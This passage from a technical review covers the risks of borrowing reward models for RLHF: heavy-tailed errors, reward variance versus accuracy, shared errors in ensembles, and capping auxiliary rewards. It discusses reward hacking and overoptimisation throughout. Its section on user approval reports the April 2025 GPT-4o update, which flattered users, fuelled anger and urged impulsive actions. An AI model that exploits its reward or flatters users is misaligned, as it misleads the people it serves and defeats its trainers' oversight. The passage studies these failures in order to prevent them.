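The result challenges the assumption behind Lemma 3.1 that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Without that limit, the ratio between a policy's probabilities and the reference policy's has no maximum, so the lemma no longer bounds coverage. The source policy is also undefined when the score is heavy-tailed, because its normalising constant, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β. Real language models write responses of limited length, so their scores have a maximum, but a few absurd responses with very high scores could still dominate the average.

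The danger is greatest when the source's score is part of the reward, because the objective then doesn't distinguish absurd responses from excellent ones.

Clipping the scores restores the assumption. If the maximum score is 10, writing top-scoring responses 1 per cent of the time adds at most 0.1 points to the average. The team has to clip each response's score, since Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the *average* score doesn't solve the problem. Clipping can do harm if very large rewards are sometimes real. In their example, an agent that trades shares would ignore the largest gains and losses. Summaries seem unlikely to vary that much in quality, so clipping would probably do little harm when a team borrows a scorer for them.

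Current reward models may not have heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a divergence of more than 13. A stronger search might find worse cases.

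Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty is enough when such errors are also independent of true quality. In one of their examples, the scorer makes large errors on responses of middling quality and none on the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all of the very highest scores go to middling responses that it overrated. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and quality explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

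In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a different safeguard. Their reward model learns a compressed representation of each response, keeping only information that predicts people's preferences. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation, far from the initial model's responses. The method penalises this distance during training. It also flags responses at distances that fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary responses would reach, and a rising share of flagged responses is a signal to stop training.

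A team can't apply this method directly to a borrowed reward model, because the method has to learn its representation along with the reward model. It may also penalise excellent responses unlike any the initial model wrote. A mild but consistent preference for length might not produce outliers, so detecting it would still require human comparisons.

### Choosing a source by its accuracy

Public leaderboards mostly rank reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference matters for reinforcement learning. Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, so if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything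 the policy usually writes, each update changes the policy very little.

They measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Their theorem states that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this lower bound. The bound holds at any reward model accuracy, including 100 per cent.

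To test it, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from UltraFeedback and from the policy itself, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Another reward model supplied the true reward. They also built a scorer that ranks every pair correctly but shrinks the differences between scores. The table gives some of their measurements, with accuracy in per cent.

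| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect ranking with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

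The compressed scorer improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models even improved the policy faster than the true reward did. This advantage did not last, because with an imperfect reward the policy's true quality stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. A combined measure of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

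The third row of the table is the most relevant to a team choosing a source reward model. A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would rank the model in that row above the other two trained ones, but that model is the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Reward models with this mismatch trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. They trained several language models with four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the RewardBench leaderboard. The reward model with the lowest leaderboard score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

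How much variance matters depends on how the team uses the source. Best-of-N sampling relies only on the ranking, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The compressed scorer would therefore have been an excellent source in the XSum experiment, which used best-of-32.

A source policy, by contrast, depends on the size of the scores. In the earlier three-response example with β = 0.5, the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. A source that scores the responses 0.1, 0.05 and 0 ranks them correctly, but its policy has a value gap of 0.123, not much better than the reference policy's 0.154. The source with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 has a gap of 0.019. Multiplying the compressed scores by ten would recover the true rewards, but a team would need human comparisons to know the right factor.

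Measuring reward variance requires no human labels. The team can sample ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts, put the sources' scores on a common scale, and compare how widely each source spreads them. Measuring accuracy requires human comparisons, preferably of responses from the team's own policy. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to reject a source that is close to guessing but too large to reliably distinguish 64 per cent accuracy from 66 per cent.

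### Agreement among sources

How much a team with few labels can trust a response that several sources score highly depends on whether those sources make the same mistakes. Suppose each of four sources ranks 70 per cent of pairs correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right 97 per cent of the time when all four agree. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds no information, and they are right 70 per cent of the time. Even if they share a single judgement on only half the pairs and err independently on the rest, their unanimous verdicts are right only 75 per cent of the time.

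Evidence suggests that reward models share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained policies against *ensembles*, groups of reward models whose scores they combined. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because in some cases every member made similar errors. An optimiser can exploit a shared error as easily as an error in a single model. Taking the lowest score in the group, a common precaution, does not help when every member overrates the response.

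Ensembles whose members had different random seeds in pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Borrowed reward models built on the same base model resemble the weaker kind of ensemble, even if different organisations fine-tuned them. Huang and colleagues' four sources also fall into two similar pairs, since two rely on the same expert summaries and the other two are T5 models.

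Disagreement between reward sources is more informative than agreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that aligning a policy to one reward model might not improve its score under another trained on the same data. When two sources rank a pair differently, a human judgement will show which is wrong. But the sources' shared errors are in pairs they rank the same way, so people also need to judge a random sample of those. If they are right on only 75 of 100 such pairs, the team knows that agreement doesn't prove a ranking correct.

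### Responses that people never judge

Shared errors can also affect training when the sources only propose responses. If every source gives low scores to some kind of good response, the transferred policies will rarely generate it, so people will rarely have the chance to prefer it. The labels remain correct but cover a narrower range of responses. This is an inference from how the algorithms choose their data, and no experiment tests it directly.

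Aouad and colleagues' proof offers some theoretical support. In their model, training doesn't change the expected reward of a response that appears in no comparison, so the learner has no basis for choosing it. They treat the rewards of all responses as independent, which makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because a real reward model can learn about one summary from judgements of similar ones. They also assume that nobody uses information about rewards to choose the pairs, which excludes selection by a source.

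In TPO, the share α of ordinary online learning limits the narrowing. Suppose the online learner now writes an unusual style of summary 1 per cent of the time, while the sources and the reference policy write it 0.01 per cent of the time. With 769 comparisons and α = 0.2, the 154 online rounds should produce it once or twice, while the other 615 rounds and all the reference policy's responses will probably never produce it. With α = 0.05, even the online rounds are more likely than not to miss it. This protection disappears at the tiny values of α that the theory recommends for weak regularisation.

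The reference policy is a second safeguard because it generates one response in every pair in theoretical TPO. If it generated the unusual style 1 per cent of the time, people would see about eight examples regardless of the sources. The risk is therefore greatest for good responses that were rare at the start, which are also what exploration is supposed to find.

The XSum experiment had a stronger safeguard, because half of the summaries that the annotator scored were unranked. Even if every source ranked a style last, the annotator would still see it half as often as without any ranking. Filling every pair with a source's favourites would remove this protection without saving any labels. TPO also stops the narrowing when it returns to ordinary learning, once the sources stop winning, but by then the model may write the neglected style less often than it did at the start.

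To check for the problem, a team could take a small random sample of the responses that all sources rank low and ask people to compare them with responses that the sources rank high. If people prefer the low-ranked response in a substantial share of pairs, the sources are screening out useful responses.

### User approval as an added reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

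ChatGPT users can rate a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training. On 29 April, OpenAI said that its GPT-4o update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the model's responses became "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

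User approval has much in common with a borrowed reward. It is cheap, plentiful and related to quality, but people may also approve of a response simply because it agrees with them. By the algebra of mixed rewards, adding it at a fixed weight weakens the rewards already in the objective. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, the reference policy writes both equally often, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.2. The policy then flatters 0.7 per cent of the time. Adding a user-approval reward that favours flattery by half a point, after weighting, raises this to 7.6 per cent. The main reward still favours honesty, but flattery is now eleven times as common. (These numbers are invented and do not describe OpenAI's training.)

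OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The same example suggests two ways tests can miss such a change. If evaluators ask users which version they like, flattery raises the test score along with the reward, so the test has the same error as the reward. If reviewers look for flattery directly but read only 20 conversations, they have about a one-in-five chance of seeing none at a rate of 7.6 per cent. A test for a specific failure has to be independent of the added reward and large enough to catch a behaviour while it is still uncommon.

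Refreshing the reward model would not have been enough. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch. New ratings can help a reward model predict approval more accurately, which doesn't solve the problem of approval being the wrong target. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out this source of overoptimisation, the difference between the labels people give and what they actually want.

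One possible safeguard is to cap the auxiliary reward so that it can never reverse the main one. Gwak and Ritter (2026) did this in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* while training a small model on mathematics problems. A response earned 1 if its answer matched the majority of the model's answers and −1 otherwise. For responses in the majority, an auxiliary reward based on the model's own token probabilities added or subtracted at most 0.05. The best version improved average accuracy on four benchmarks by about two percentage points over the same training without the auxiliary reward.

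The cap does not always keep the auxiliary score's influence small, because the training method, GRPO, divides the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt by their standard deviation. If four of eight responses match the majority and four do not, the auxiliary score remains a small adjustment. If all eight match, their main rewards are equal and they differ only in the auxiliary score. Four scores of +0.05 and four of −0.05 then become +1 and −1. A cap ten times smaller would give the same result because, as Gwak and Ritter point out, the auxiliary weight approximately cancels.

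The same could happen to a team that adds a capped source to a reward fitted to human comparisons. As the policy improves, the group of responses it samples for a prompt may all get nearly the same human-fitted reward. Dividing by each group's standard deviation would then turn small differences in the source's score into large updates. Dividing by a fixed constant instead would keep the source's influence small.
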